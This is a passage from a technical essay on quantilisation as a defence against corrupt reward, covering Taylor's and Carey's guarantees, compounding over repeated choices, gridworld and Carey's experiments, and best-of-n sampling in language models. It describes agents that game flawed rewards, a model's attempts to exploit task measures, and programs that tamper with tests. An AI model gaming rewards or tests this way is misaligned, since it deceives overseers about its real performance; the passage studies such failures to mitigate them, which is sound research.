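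As MIRI puts it, an agent that draws from the top 10 per cent has an expected hidden cost at most 10 times that of D, and one that draws from the top 1 per cent at most 100 times. The household robot reaches this limit exactly at p = 0.2, where its expected hidden cost is D's 0.01 divided by 0.2, or 0.05, because all the hidden cost lies in an option that clears the cut-off. If people had instead damaged the floor while the robot stood in the hall, which is below the cut-off, the quantiliser would have avoided that harm.

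The bound requires an estimate of k but not a list of dangerous options. It also allows a single option to be arbitrarily bad, whereas the corrupt reward model assumes that true reward never falls below 0. An accident with a hidden cost of 5,000 that happens once in a million choices under D adds 0.005 to k. With p = 0.1, the quantiliser's expected cost from such accidents is at most 0.05.

### No better score for the same protection

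Taylor's second theorem states that a quantiliser earns the most observed reward of any strategy that guarantees an expected hidden cost of at most 1/p times D's, whatever the hidden cost is.

If a strategy chose some option a with a probability above D(a)/p, and all the hidden cost lay in that option, the strategy's expected cost would be more than 1/p times D's. So a strategy that guarantees an expected cost of at most 1/p times D's must keep every option's probability at or below D(a)/p. The quantiliser is the strategy that earns the most observed reward within these caps. It gives the best-scoring option its full cap, then the next best, and continues until the probabilities add up to 1.

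An option that D never contains has a cap of zero, and Carey proves that giving it any probability at all forfeits the guarantee.

A robot that always bakes makes baking about 11 times as likely as it is under D. A quantiliser with p = 0.09 makes any action at most about 11 times as likely. Its expected observed reward is slightly higher than the baking robot's (0.91 against 0.90), but its expected true reward is lower (0.80 against 0.90) because it sometimes showers and the baking robot never does. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers every possible hidden cost, including one that falls entirely on baking. A designer who knew that the shower was the problem would remove it from the options.

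For the same reason, designers have no general reason to also cut off the very top of the ranking, where a false reading is most likely. If the robot skipped the top 1 per cent of D and drew from the next 30 per cent, it would never shower, and its expected true reward would rise from 0.84 to 0.86. But its cap on every other option would not change, so the guarantee against an unknown cost would be no stronger, and the observed reward would be lower. Skipping the top is worthwhile only if designers have reason to think that harm is concentrated there.

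### Choosing p

A smaller p raises the average observed reward of the eligible options, but it also raises the limit on hidden cost. The guaranteed true reward is the difference between the two:

guarantee = (average observed reward in the top share p) − k/p

If scores under D are uniform on 0 to 1, the top share p has scores between 1 − p and 1, which average 1 − p/2. The guarantee is then

1 − p/2 − k/p

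Its derivative with respect to p is −1/2 + k/p², which is zero at

p = √(2k)

With k = 0.005, this gives p = 0.1. The agent gives up 0.05 of observed reward on average and its expected hidden cost is at most another 0.05, so the guarantee is 0.9. Imitating D would guarantee only 0.495.

| Average hidden cost k | Best p | Guaranteed true reward | Guarantee from imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
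| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.495 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, quantilising is the same as imitation. If k is higher still, the guarantee is negative even for imitation, so an agent that can do nothing at no cost should do nothing.

Too small a p can cancel all the benefit of optimising. With k = 0.005, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.01 raises average observed reward by only 0.045, but it raises the limit on hidden cost from 0.05 to 0.5. The guarantee falls to 0.495, no better than imitation, and at p = 0.005 it is just below zero.

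Scores are rarely uniform, but a similar rule holds for any smooth distribution of scores. Widening the share slightly adds options that score at the cut-off, which lowers the average, and it also lowers the limit on hidden cost. At the best p these effects balance, which happens when

(average eligible score) − (score at the cut-off) = k/p

In the uniform case both sides equal p/2. The designers can estimate the left-hand side by sampling from D and scoring the samples. But the scores contain no information about k, so the designers have to get it another way, for example by auditing a random sample of what people did with the robot.

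The rule is sensible in extreme cases. If all options have the same observed reward, departing from D gains nothing, so the agent should imitate D. If D had no hidden cost, the agent could safely take the option in D with the highest observed reward. With any positive hidden cost and a continuous range of options, maximising has no guarantee, because the bound k/p grows without limit as p approaches zero, while observed reward cannot exceed 1.

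### The same bound for corrupt states

The quantilising agent of Everitt and colleagues is a special case of Taylor's when the agent can stay in any state and D gives every state the same probability, 1/|S|. The candidate set then makes up a share p = |S^δ|/|S| of D. If each of q corrupt states has a hidden cost of 1 and every other state has none, k is q/|S|, so

k/p = (q/|S|) / (|S^δ|/|S|) = q/|S^δ|

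This is the chance of a corrupt draw in the state-based bound. The two guarantees differ because the state-based one values each honest candidate at only δ, while Taylor's uses the average observed reward. In the evenly spread profile with 100 states and a threshold of 0.8, the state-based guarantee is 0.76. Taylor's is 0.90 − 1/21, or about 0.85, which is exactly what the agent earns in expectation. The formula p = √(2k) also matches the threshold 1 − √(2a) that gave the highest expected true reward when rewards were evenly spread.

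With a base distribution drawn from real behaviour, the robot's chance of showering doesn't depend on how finely the designers describe the house. When they split the shower into ten positions, the uniform draw became far more likely to end in the shower. Under the operators' D, the ten positions together still have a probability of 1 per cent, so with p = 0.2 the robot still showers 5 per cent of the time. This approach does require the designers to trust the operators.

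### When observed reward also misses benefits

Taylor's theorems assume that the observed reward leaves out only harm. Ordinary behaviour can also do good that nobody thought to reward. Suppose the robot's operators looked in on an elderly resident whenever they dusted her room. A quantiliser that only bakes and does laundry would stop these visits and get a higher observed reward.

Carey allows for this by splitting performance into the observed reward U and an unobserved part I, which can be positive or negative. The demonstrations are adequate if the average of I under D is at least −k. Whether quantilising is the right compromise between maximising and imitating depends on the range of I.

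If the unobserved part is at most c, quantilising gives the best guarantee. The proof applies Taylor's bound to c − I, which is never negative and averages at most k + c under D. The quantiliser's expected performance is therefore at least

(average observed reward in the top share p) − k/p − c(1 − p)/p

When c = 0, this is Taylor's guarantee. The last term appears because unrecorded benefits in ordinary behaviour can offset harm and so hide it. If the harm in D averages 0.05 and the benefits average 0.045, the net loss is 0.005, but the quantiliser may select the harmful actions and leave out the beneficial ones. If scores are uniform, k = 0.005 and p = 0.1, then allowing hidden benefits of up to 0.005 lowers the guarantee from 0.9 to 0.855.

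The answer changes if the unobserved part instead has a lower limit of −c and no upper limit. A maximiser then loses at most c, so it is guaranteed the highest observed reward minus c. An imitator is guaranteed the average observed reward under D minus k. A quantiliser with p below 1 never chooses some of the options in D. In the worst case, every option it chooses has a hidden harm of c, while the others have hidden benefits large enough to keep the average hidden cost under D within k. The quantiliser then loses c, as the maximiser can, but its observed reward is lower.

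| Largest hidden harm c | Maximise | Quantilise, p = 0.1 | Imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.495 |

These figures again assume uniform scores and k = 0.005. Maximising is best if the possible harm is small and imitating is best if it is large, with the change at c = 0.505. Quantilising is not best for any value of c.

If the unobserved part has no limit in either direction, only imitating D has a guarantee. Any other strategy chooses some option more often than D does and another less often. The first could carry an unobserved harm and the second an unobserved benefit, in proportions that cancel out under D. As both grow, the demonstrations remain adequate, but the strategy's expected loss increases without limit.

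Everitt and colleagues avoid this difficulty by limiting the number of corrupt states instead of the average error, so a hidden benefit in one state can't offset harm in another.

MIRI describes a related weakness, which arises when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. If half the actions in D have hidden effects worth +100 and the other half −100, they do no harm on average. But if the harmful half all have higher observed reward than the rest, a quantiliser with any p up to 0.5 loses 100 on every action. Designers could not have foreseen this loss from the average result of the demonstrations alone.

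Taylor's guarantee is most convincing for narrow tasks, where designers have reason to think that the measure mostly overstates performance and that ordinary behaviour brings few benefits that the measure misses. An agent that acts across a whole economy is closer to Carey's unlimited case. Even in narrow tasks, Carey's experiments did not always match the theory.

### Repeated choices

Taylor's bound applies to one draw. An agent that quantilises each of T successive choices separately can make a particular sequence of choices up to (1/p)^T times as likely as it is under D. With p = 0.1 and three choices, this factor can reach 1,000.

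Suppose the household robot can reach a cupboard of dangerous chemicals with a three-digit lock. People who play with the lock press digits at random and open it once in a thousand attempts. Suppose also that the observed reward for each press is highest for the correct digit. A robot that quantilises each press with p = 0.1 will then choose the correct digit every time and always open the cupboard, even though no single press is more than ten times as likely as it would be for a person. If the robot instead quantilised the whole three-digit sequence with p = 0.1, it would open the cupboard at most once in a hundred attempts.

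Quantilising whole plans keeps the factor at 1/p however long the plan is, but on long tasks it barely improves on imitation. Suppose a task involves 100 independent choices, each with scores uniform on 0 to 1 under D. Good and bad choices mostly cancel out, so the top tenth of D's plans average only about 0.55 per choice, against 0.5 for D as a whole. Quantilising each choice separately at p = 0.1 would raise the average to 0.95, but the factor could reach 10¹⁰⁰. Keeping the overall factor within 10 would require a p of about 0.98 for each choice, which would lower the average to about 0.51.

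The compounding matters only if harm depends on combinations of choices. If the total hidden cost is a sum of separate costs, each depending on one independent choice, then each cost grows by at most a factor of 1/p, and so does the total. To rely on this, the designers would have to be sure that nothing in the environment works like the lock. That is hard to check, because every individual choice in a harmful sequence can look ordinary.

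Repetition also weakens the protection of an agent that draws among states. The quantilising agent of Everitt and colleagues draws once and stays. If it drew a new state every day, with a 10 per cent chance each time of picking a corrupt one, the chance that it would meet at least one in 20 draws would be

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

If the robot loses only a day's work by spending a day in the shower, redrawing helps, because the robot still loses about 10 per cent of its days on average but no longer risks being stuck there for good. If one visit causes permanent damage, redrawing makes that damage very likely. Keeping the total risk over 20 draws at 10 per cent would require a risk of about 0.5 per cent per draw, which would take about 19 times as many candidates with the same number of corrupt ones.

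### Limiting time instead of single actions

Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control for finite MDPs (2018, listed in LessWrong's *Quantilization*) addresses the problem of compounding by limiting how much more time the agent spends in each state than a trusted reference policy would, instead of limiting each action separately.

The hidden cost is now a penalty attached to states. It is never negative, and it averages at most k over the states that the reference policy visits. Let d_π(s) again be policy π's time share in state s, but with later time steps counting for less, and let d_D(s) be the reference policy's share. In the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the state where the ratio of the two is greatest. The guaranteed reward of π is therefore

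(average observed reward under π) − k × max over s of d_π(s)/d_D(s)

and a *quantilal* policy is one that makes this as large as possible. The greatest ratio takes the place of 1/p, and the designers no longer have to choose p, because solving the problem determines the ratio. If the agent could divide its time among the states in any way it liked, the answer would be an ordinary quantiliser over states. Usually it can't, since it has to pass through some states to reach others.

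The ratio for a state already reflects all the choices that lead there, so it doesn't compound. Suppose the state includes whether the cupboard is open. A robot that always opens it makes the open-cupboard state about 1,000 times as common as the reference policy does. With k = 0.005, the deduction is about 5, more than any observed reward between 0 and 1 could offset. If the reference policy never reaches some state, the ratio there is infinite and the agent must avoid that state.

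There is always a quantilal policy that depends only on the current state and the time. If later steps are discounted by a constant factor per step, a stationary policy is enough, though it may have to choose some actions at random. Linear programming finds a quantilal policy in polynomial time, so this form of quantilising is not fundamentally harder than ordinary maximising. The general agent of Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, has to assess every stationary policy.

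The method is similar to Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty on time shares. Their χ² penalty averages over all states, so it can allow a very high ratio in a state that the base policy rarely visits, whereas the quantilal guarantee depends on the single highest ratio.

Quantilal control requires the agent to know the transition probabilities, which a reinforcement learner usually has to discover. It also requires harm to depend only on the state. If the description of the house left out the lock and the cupboard, the agent could still enter the code without spending an unusual amount of time in any state it recognised. Including the whole history in the state would fix this, but the number of states would then grow exponentially with the length of the task.

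### Dependence on the base distribution

MIRI's case for the quantiliser relies on D making dangerous strategies rare. For example, a system meant to reduce cancer rates might increase deaths from another disease. If D makes this strategy very unlikely, the quantiliser is unlikely to adopt it even if it scores well. The same reasoning applies to seizing resources or building a separate maximiser. The satisficing agent discussed earlier lacks this protection.

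The protection is only as good as D. If people cause a serious accident once in a thousand choices, and accidents score well, a quantiliser with p = 0.01 may do so once in ten. Demonstrators may also exploit the measure, as Claude Opus 4.6 often tried to do in the MirrorCode tasks. If 80 per cent of D consisted of exploits that all scored higher than the honest attempts, a quantiliser with any p up to 0.8 would choose only exploits.

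Sampling uniformly from everything the agent can physically do is no safer. Almost all random sequences of joint movements leave the robot twitching on the floor. If one sequence in a trillion bakes a cake, p has to be about one in a trillion for the robot to bake with any regularity, which raises the limit on hidden cost to a trillion times k. If D instead comes from people operating the robot, baking makes up 9 per cent of it and a modest p is enough.

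One objection is that quantilising is just maximising with limited output. Drawing from the top share p is roughly equivalent to taking the best of 1/p samples, which takes log₂(1/p) bits to identify, or about 3.3 bits for p = 0.1 and 20 for p = 10⁻⁶. An ideal optimiser limited to that many bits of output would do about as well, so if such an optimiser is dangerous, a quantiliser should be too. The argument is persuasive when D covers arbitrary strings of computer code, where a short string can start a very powerful program. It is much weaker when D covers what people do with a household robot, because 3.3 bits then only select among things people already do. How small p can safely be therefore depends on how much harm the rarest behaviour in D could do.

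Any limit of this kind also excludes very good options that people rarely or never choose. If an outstanding treatment plan appears once in a million times under D, a quantiliser with p = 0.1 proposes it at most once in a hundred thousand times. The cap depends only on how common an option is, so it restricts rare good options as much as rare disastrous ones. Taylor suggests a partial remedy that MIRI calls targeted-impact quantilisation. The designers specify a domain where the agent must have low impact and give it more freedom elsewhere, but they would need to know in advance which domain is dangerous.

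Even with a good D, the right p depends on which high-scoring options are harmful. In the plateau profile, with a uniform D, p = 0.01 leaves only the corrupt state and p = 1 includes the 49 mediocre ones, while p = 0.51 excludes the mediocre states and leaves the corrupt state as one of 51. If every high-scoring option were corrupt, no choice of p would help, and the designers would need a better measure of reward.

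An agent can instead accept every option that scores within a fixed margin of the best, much as the δ-quantilising agent does. This rule admits fewer mediocre options, because they must meet the same score cutoff however common they are. It is also more likely to accept only corrupt options, as it does in the sparse profile when the threshold is 0.8.

The designers may be able to make the environment more suitable by rewarding the robot for baking one cake and nothing more, and by leaving the ingredients and a working oven within reach. There is then at least one safe way to get close to the highest possible score, and probably many similar ones, so the top scorers include plenty of safe options to draw from. Because the reward is capped, the designers also know the highest score, which makes the margin easier to set. They still have to judge correctly that a safe route exists. That is plausible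 for a cake, which people know how to bake, but much less so for a task that nobody has yet managed to do.

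## What the experiments measured

Everitt and colleagues tested their quantilising agent in a world they designed to contain good options. The world is a grid of 25 tiles, and the agent's state is the tile it is on. The agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. One, two or four of the tiles are goals, with a true reward of 0.9. One tile is corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Each empty tile has a reward of 0.1, and walking into a wall gives a reward of 0. The grid doesn't reset when the agent reaches a goal or the corrupt tile, so the agent can stay on either for the rest of the run.

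The experiment compared quantilising agents at three thresholds with two versions of Q-learning, one that took a random action 10 per cent of the time and one that chose its actions by softmax. The highest threshold, 0.8, comes from the formula 1 − √a with one corrupt state in 25. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps in Aslanides's *AIXIjs*, a program that runs reinforcement learning agents in a web browser. The table gives the average observed reward, then the average true reward. The last row gives the calculated rewards expected from a uniform draw among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

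| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923, 0.009 | 0.921, 0.031 | 0.924, 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671, 0.035 | 0.671, 0.074 | 0.657, 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.838, 0.378 | 0.934, 0.594 | 0.918, 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.943, 0.133 | 0.931, 0.621 | 0.926, 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.979, 0.049 | 0.944, 0.504 | 0.915, 0.765 |
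| *Uniform draw (calculated)* | 0.950, 0.450 | 0.933, 0.600 | 0.920, 0.720 |

With four goal tiles, the quantilising agents earned a true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, while Q-learning earned 0.009. Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile in every version of the grid, even when there were more goal tiles. The softmax agent gave up about a third of the highest possible observed reward and gained very little true reward. The quantilising agents gave up much less and gained far more, so giving up observed reward is not enough by itself to earn a high true reward.

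### What a uniform draw predicts

All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so each admits only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile, and the choice of threshold should make no difference. With n goal tiles, a uniform draw picks a goal with probability n/(n + 1), and the expected true reward is 0.9 × n/(n + 1).

Observed and true reward differ by 1 on the corrupt tile and are equal everywhere else, so the gap between their published averages is the share of time the agent spent on the corrupt tile. This share is about 90 per cent for Q-learning and between 55 and 64 per cent for softmax. A quantilising agent should stay on the tile it draws, so for such an agent the gap should also be the share of runs that ended on the corrupt tile. The next table gives that share out of 100.

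| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.2 | 46 | 34 | 18 |
| δ = 0.5 | 81 | 31 | 26 |
| δ = 0.8 | 93 | 44 | 15 |
| *Expected from a uniform draw* | 50 | 33 | 20 |

With two and four goal tiles, the results fit the prediction well. A hundred draws with a one in three chance of corruption will typically give 33 corrupt runs, plus or minus about five. The 44 corrupt runs at a threshold of 0.8 are rather high, but one such result among six is not surprising. The runs were also all or nothing, as the theory requires. For example, with two goal tiles and a threshold of 0.2, 66 runs at 0.9 and 34 at 0 would have an average of 0.594 and a standard deviation of 0.43, which match the published figures.

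Everitt and colleagues remark that the threshold with the highest true reward varies with the number of goal tiles. With two and four goal tiles, the best threshold was 0.5 in one case and 0.8 in the other, but this difference is probably just luck, because all three agents were drawing from the same tiles.

The results also agree with the bound δ(1 − q/|S^δ|). At a threshold of 0.8, it guarantees an expected true reward of 0.64 with four goal tiles and 0.53 with two. The measured averages were 0.765 and 0.504. The second is slightly below the bound, but the bound applies to the expectation, and the average of a hundred draws can easily fall short of that by 0.03. The grid does not meet the condition on high rewards, because at least 20 of its 25 tiles are worth only 0.1, but this form of the bound does not require that condition.

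### The shortfall with one goal tile

With a single goal tile, a uniform draw should earn 0.45 at every threshold. The measured averages were 0.378, 0.133 and 0.049. At a threshold of 0.5 the bound guarantees 0.25, nearly twice what the agent earned, and at 0.8 it guarantees 0.4, about eight times what the agent earned. Chance can't explain these shortfalls, because an agent equally likely to draw either tile would almost never end up on the corrupt one in 81 runs out of 100, let alone 93.

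The runs in which the agent avoided the corrupt tile earned oddly little reward. At a threshold of 0.2, there were 54 such runs. If each had earned 0.9 per step, the overall average would have been 0.486, but it was 0.378, which means that they earned only 0.7. The same calculation gives 0.7 at the other two thresholds. The published standard deviations also fit runs that earned either 0 or 0.7.

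Perhaps the goal tile in this version of the grid was worth 0.7 instead of the stated 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 would then exclude it and leave only the corrupt tile, which would explain why nearly every run ended there. But then all 100 runs should have ended there, and seven did not. It also would not explain the difference between the two lower thresholds, since both would admit the goal tile. Alternatively, the agent may have spent a quarter of its time on empty tiles in every run that avoided the corrupt tile, which would also average 0.7. This would not explain the difference between the two lower thresholds either.

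Everitt and colleagues do not explain the low figures, and the overview of agents that Aslanides provides with the program does not describe the quantilising agent, so the cause is unknown. The theorem's proof covers any environment that matches its assumptions, so either the program or the grid must have differed from the published description in the one-goal runs. This is a reason for some caution about the other runs too, even though their results match the theory closely.

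### How much observed reward was at stake

In the first table, the quantilising agents gave up almost no observed reward. With four goal tiles, their observed reward was 0.915 to 0.926, compared with 0.924 for Q-learning. With two goal tiles, they got slightly more observed reward than Q-learning, even though only Q-learning was designed to maximise it.

This happened because Q-learning kept taking random actions to explore after it had found the corrupt tile, which lowered its observed reward by about 0.08 per step. A maximiser that stopped exploring once it had learned the rewards would stay on the corrupt tile and observe a reward of 1. Compared with that maximiser, a uniform draw gives up 0.05 of observed reward with one goal tile, 0.07 with two and 0.08 with four. The loss with four goal tiles happens to equal Q-learning's loss from exploration, so the two agents score equally on observed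 reward.

Even the full sacrifice of observed reward could not have been large, because a goal tile's reward is only 0.1 below the corrupt tile's observed reward. The grid resembles the plateau profile but has far fewer good states. It therefore shows that quantilising can increase true reward, but it is a poor test of how much observed reward quantilising gives up.

The experiment also can't show how to choose the threshold, because no tile has a reward between 0.1 and 0.9. If the four goal tiles were worth 0.5 instead, thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 would still include them, and the agent would have an expected observed reward of 0.6 and an expected true reward of 0.4. A threshold of 0.8 would leave only the corrupt tile, and the agent would earn no true reward. A grid with several levels of honest reward would be a better test, because changing the threshold would then change both how much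 observed reward the agent gives up and how well it is protected.

### Carey's three tasks

Carey tested quantilising on harder tasks, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. In three standard environments, he gave the agent a different reward from the one that measured success. In each, an agent that maximised the observed reward scored well while doing the task badly.

- **Mountain Car.** A car starts between two hills and has to reach a finish line on the right. The true reward is −1 per time step, so faster is better. The observed reward is how far to the right the car is at each step. The maximiser parked on the right-hand hill and did not cross the line.
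- **Hopper.** A simulated jumping robot has to stay up and move forward. The true reward is 1 per time step plus the distance covered. The observed reward is the average forward lean at the ankle. The maximiser leaned forward and fell over.
- **Video Pinball.** The observed reward is the score in an Atari game. The true reward is that score minus a penalty for time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers at the upper right, where it can bounce indefinitely. The maximiser trapped the ball there.

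Forward lean was a reasonable measure to use in Hopper because other researchers had used it to help simulated figures learn to walk, and Carey found that it went together with better performance in the human demonstrations. Quantilising is meant for measures like this, which are informative over ordinary behaviour but fail when an agent maximises them.

Carey played all 901 Mountain Car demonstrations himself, and a student volunteer played most of the 3,835 for Hopper. For Video Pinball he used 380 recorded games from a public collection. He built each quantiliser by behavioural cloning, training a neural network to copy the actions in the top share p of the demonstrations. He trained an imitator (p = 1) in the same way on all the demonstrations. The results cover shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, although the description of the method mentions only shares from 0.125 to 0.5. Carey trained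 each quantiliser five times from different random starting points.

The maximisers used a different standard reinforcement learning algorithm for each task. For Mountain Car, Carey chose SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, because it performed well when he gave it the true reward. A deep Q-learning agent got stuck even with the true reward. The SARSA agent's failure with the observed reward is therefore good evidence that the reward was at fault and not the learning algorithm.

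### Better than maximising, seldom better than imitating

The quantilisers earned more true reward than the maximiser in all three tasks. Carey's theory did not guarantee this in Mountain Car or Hopper, where the hidden part of the reward has no upper or lower limit.

The imitator was much harder to beat than the maximiser. In Hopper, the quantiliser with p = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger shares did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than the imitator, so the best share was the whole set of demonstrations. The abstract's claim that quantilising "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is accurate for the maximiser but not for the imitator, which Carey also calls a baseline when discussing the results.

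The comparison with imitation matters because anyone who has the demonstrations needed for a quantiliser could train an imitator instead. An imitator doesn't use the observed reward, so errors in the reward can't affect it. If the quantiliser does no better than the imitator, the observed reward has contributed nothing useful, and ranking the demonstrations by it may have done harm.

In Mountain Car, the ranking may well have favoured the wrong demonstrations. A driver who lingers on the right-hand slope collects more observed reward than one who crosses the line at once, so the top share could include many slow drives. Carey does not say whether this happened. In Hopper, he expected the ranking to help, because the demonstrations with the most forward lean also had higher true reward on average. The gain there came from copying better players, so it is less informative about protection against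 losses in true reward that the observed reward doesn't capture.

Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where the theoretical guarantee for quantilisers applies, because the hidden part of the reward is a penalty and can never be positive. In theory, the case for quantilising should therefore be strongest here, but quantilising did worse than imitation. Carey notes this but doesn't explain it in detail.

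The result is consistent with the theorem, which gives a minimum for the quantiliser's true reward but does not guarantee that it will do better than the imitator. Suppose 5 per cent of the human players trapped the ball throughout their games and had the highest scores. A quantiliser with p = 0.1 would then trap the ball half the time. Its average penalty would be ten times the imitator's and could easily outweigh its higher score. Carey leaves the size of the penalty as a parameter that expresses how much the designer dislikes the trick, so which agent does better could depend on that choice.

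The number of demonstrations may also matter. The top 1 per cent of the 3,835 Hopper demonstrations is about 38, compared with nine for Mountain Car and four for Video Pinball. A network trained on four games of pinball will encounter many positions that did not occur in any of them. Quantilising clearly succeeded only on Hopper, which had the most demonstrations, but three tasks are too few to show that this was the reason.

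### How closely the trained agents followed the theory

The quantilisers only approximated the top share of the demonstrations and, as Carey notes, learned from a sample of human behaviour rather than the full base distribution. The Hopper experiment also departed from the theory in a more specific way.

Demonstrators controlled the robot with six keys, which let them push each of its three joints forwards or backwards or leave it alone. Carey's networks predicted how likely a demonstrator was to do each of these. The agent then applied the average of the predicted movements, weighted by their probabilities, instead of picking one at random. If the network gave equal probabilities to a forward push and a backward push, the agent did not move the joint. If it gave a forward push a 70 per cent chance and no push a 30 per cent chance, the agent pushed forwards at 70 per cent of full strength,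 which no demonstrator could have done.

An agent of this kind always does the same thing in the same situation, and it may take actions that appear nowhere in the demonstrations. Carey's theory gives no guarantee for an agent that does so. The imitator used the same averaging, so the comparison is fair. But the result supports training on the best-scoring demonstrations more than it supports choosing at random among them, and the guarantees depend on that random choice.

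The gridworld and Carey's tasks partly complement each other. In the gridworld, the agent drew at random, at least with two and four goal tiles, and the results matched the theory almost exactly. However, the environment was so simple that a short calculation would have predicted them. Carey's tasks were much more realistic, but his agents followed the theory only loosely, and their results were mixed.

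### Later tests

Later work on quantilising in reinforcement learning seems scarce. Carey mentions that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch arrived at the method independently in 2017 for a different purpose. Their agent plans its actions with a model of the world learned from data, and scores each plan by the performance the model predicts. Errors in the model act like corrupt reward, since the plan with the highest prediction may be one the model is wrong about. Their paper does not analyse in much detail why quantilising helps.

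Researchers still build small worlds with a flawed reward, but mostly to test remedies other than quantilisation. Mancuso and colleagues used one to test their method of detecting corrupt states, and Laidlaw and colleagues used the tomato garden to test their penalty on time shares. More recently, *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) reported that an agent trained only on the observed reward scored 23 but earned a true reward of 0, because it had learned to use a "cover" action and never made a delivery. A second agent, trained under a constraint, also scored 23 but earned a true reward of 2 and never used the "cover" action.

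This second agent gave up no observed reward, an apparent advantage over any quantiliser. However, the figures come from each agent's final policy, and the constrained agent trained for 800 episodes while the other trained for 500. The constrained agent also matched the other's score without the exploit, which was possible only because legitimate behaviour in this grid could score as much as the exploit. The shower and the lagoon have no legitimate alternative that scores as highly.

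A direct test of quantilising would need planted exploits of this kind and an agent that can quantilise over long sequences of actions. Kolb proposes such a test in *Scalable Soft Optimization*. It would alter standard reinforcement learning environments so that each has both a flawed reward and a true one, then compare a quantilising agent with soft Q-learning, an established algorithm. The proposal reports no results, but it does address how to train a quantiliser without listing every state or collecting demonstrations, a problem that the two earlier experiments avoided.

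Kolb starts from a reference policy whose typical behaviour is harmless. Ideally, the agent would sample whole runs from this policy and keep only those whose total reward r reaches a threshold β. Most random runs in a long task would fall short, which would make this very slow, and an all-or-nothing cut-off gives a learning algorithm little guidance. Kolb therefore replaces the cut-off with a smooth weight,

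σ((r − β)/α)

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. As α shrinks towards zero, the curve becomes a step at β and the agent becomes a quantiliser. As β grows very large, the weight instead becomes proportional to an exponential of the reward, which is the weighting that soft Q-learning already uses.

In practice, with α = 1, the change caps the total reward r by replacing it with log σ(r − β). With a threshold of 100, raising a run's total from 90 to 100 increases the transformed reward by about 9.3, while raising it from 100 to 110 adds only about 0.7. Further increases add almost nothing. A boat that could score 120 by circling the lagoon or 110 by winning the race would therefore have almost no incentive to prefer circling, and the reference policy would largely determine how often it did each. Simply maximising a capped reward would instead leave the agent free to reach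 the cap by any route, however unusual.

Kolb identifies two complications. First, the cap applies to the total over a whole run, so the agent's state must include the sum it has earned so far. Second, when the environment is partly random, the agent can't make its runs follow the intended distribution, because it controls only its own actions. An agent that ignored this would sometimes take too many risks and sometimes too few. The quantilising version would inherit soft Q-learning's standard correction for excessive risk-taking, but Kolb expects that a good solution would need further changes.

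## Approximate quantilising in language models

Developers of language models already use best-of-n sampling, which approximates quantilising and needs no new training. The language model writes n answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the developers keep the highest-scoring answer. The reward model is a second network trained to predict how people would judge an answer. Its score is the observed reward, the answer's real quality is the true reward, and the language model's ordinary outputs follow the base distribution D.

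Best-of-n can only return an answer that the model has written. If the model writes answer y with probability D(y), the chance that y appears at least once in n attempts is at most nD(y), so the chance that best-of-n returns y is also at most nD(y). No answer therefore becomes more than n times as likely as before, and the expected hidden cost is at most nk. A quantiliser with p = 1/n has the same cap and bound. The cap doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy, so it holds however bad the scores are.

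Suppose that one in a thousand of a model's programs tampers with the tests meant to check it, and that these programs get the highest scores. Best-of-10 returns one of them about 1 per cent of the time, best-of-100 about 9.5 per cent, and best-of-1,000 about 63 per cent. Quantilisers with the same caps return one 1, 10 and 100 per cent of the time.

### Less score for the same cap

Best-of-n is simpler than a quantiliser, but its average score is lower. Let u be an answer's percentile by score, from 0 to 1. The best of n answers has a percentile below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so the density of its percentile is n·uⁿ⁻¹. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this form in its analysis. The density reaches the cap of n only at u = 1, and the average percentile is n/(n + 1). A quantiliser with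 p = 1/n chooses evenly from the top 1/n of answers, so its average percentile is 1 − 1/(2n).

For n = 10, these averages are 91 per cent for best-of-n and 95 per cent for the quantiliser. The best of ten answers falls outside the model's top tenth about 35 per cent of the time, whereas the quantiliser's answer never does. Best-of-n needs 19 samples to reach an average of 95 per cent, which raises its cap to 19.

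Developers who know which score marks the top tenth can quantilise by sampling until an answer reaches it, which takes ten attempts on average. If they don't know that score, they can draw 100 answers and pick one at random from the best ten. The cap is then 100/10 = 10 and the average percentile is 94.6, but this method uses ten times as many samples as best-of-10.

Either way, the cap applies to a single selection among whole answers, and it compounds over successive choices as a quantiliser's does. It also compounds if developers repeatedly train a model to imitate its own best-of-10 answers. After two rounds, an answer can be up to 100 times as likely as it was originally.

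### How true quality rises and falls

The standard early measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxy reward models on its judgements, and then optimised against the proxies. They measured the strength of optimisation by KL divergence, which is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become.

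The gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The whole gain is gone at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Best-of-n reached both the improvement and the decline at a lower KL divergence than reinforcement learning did.

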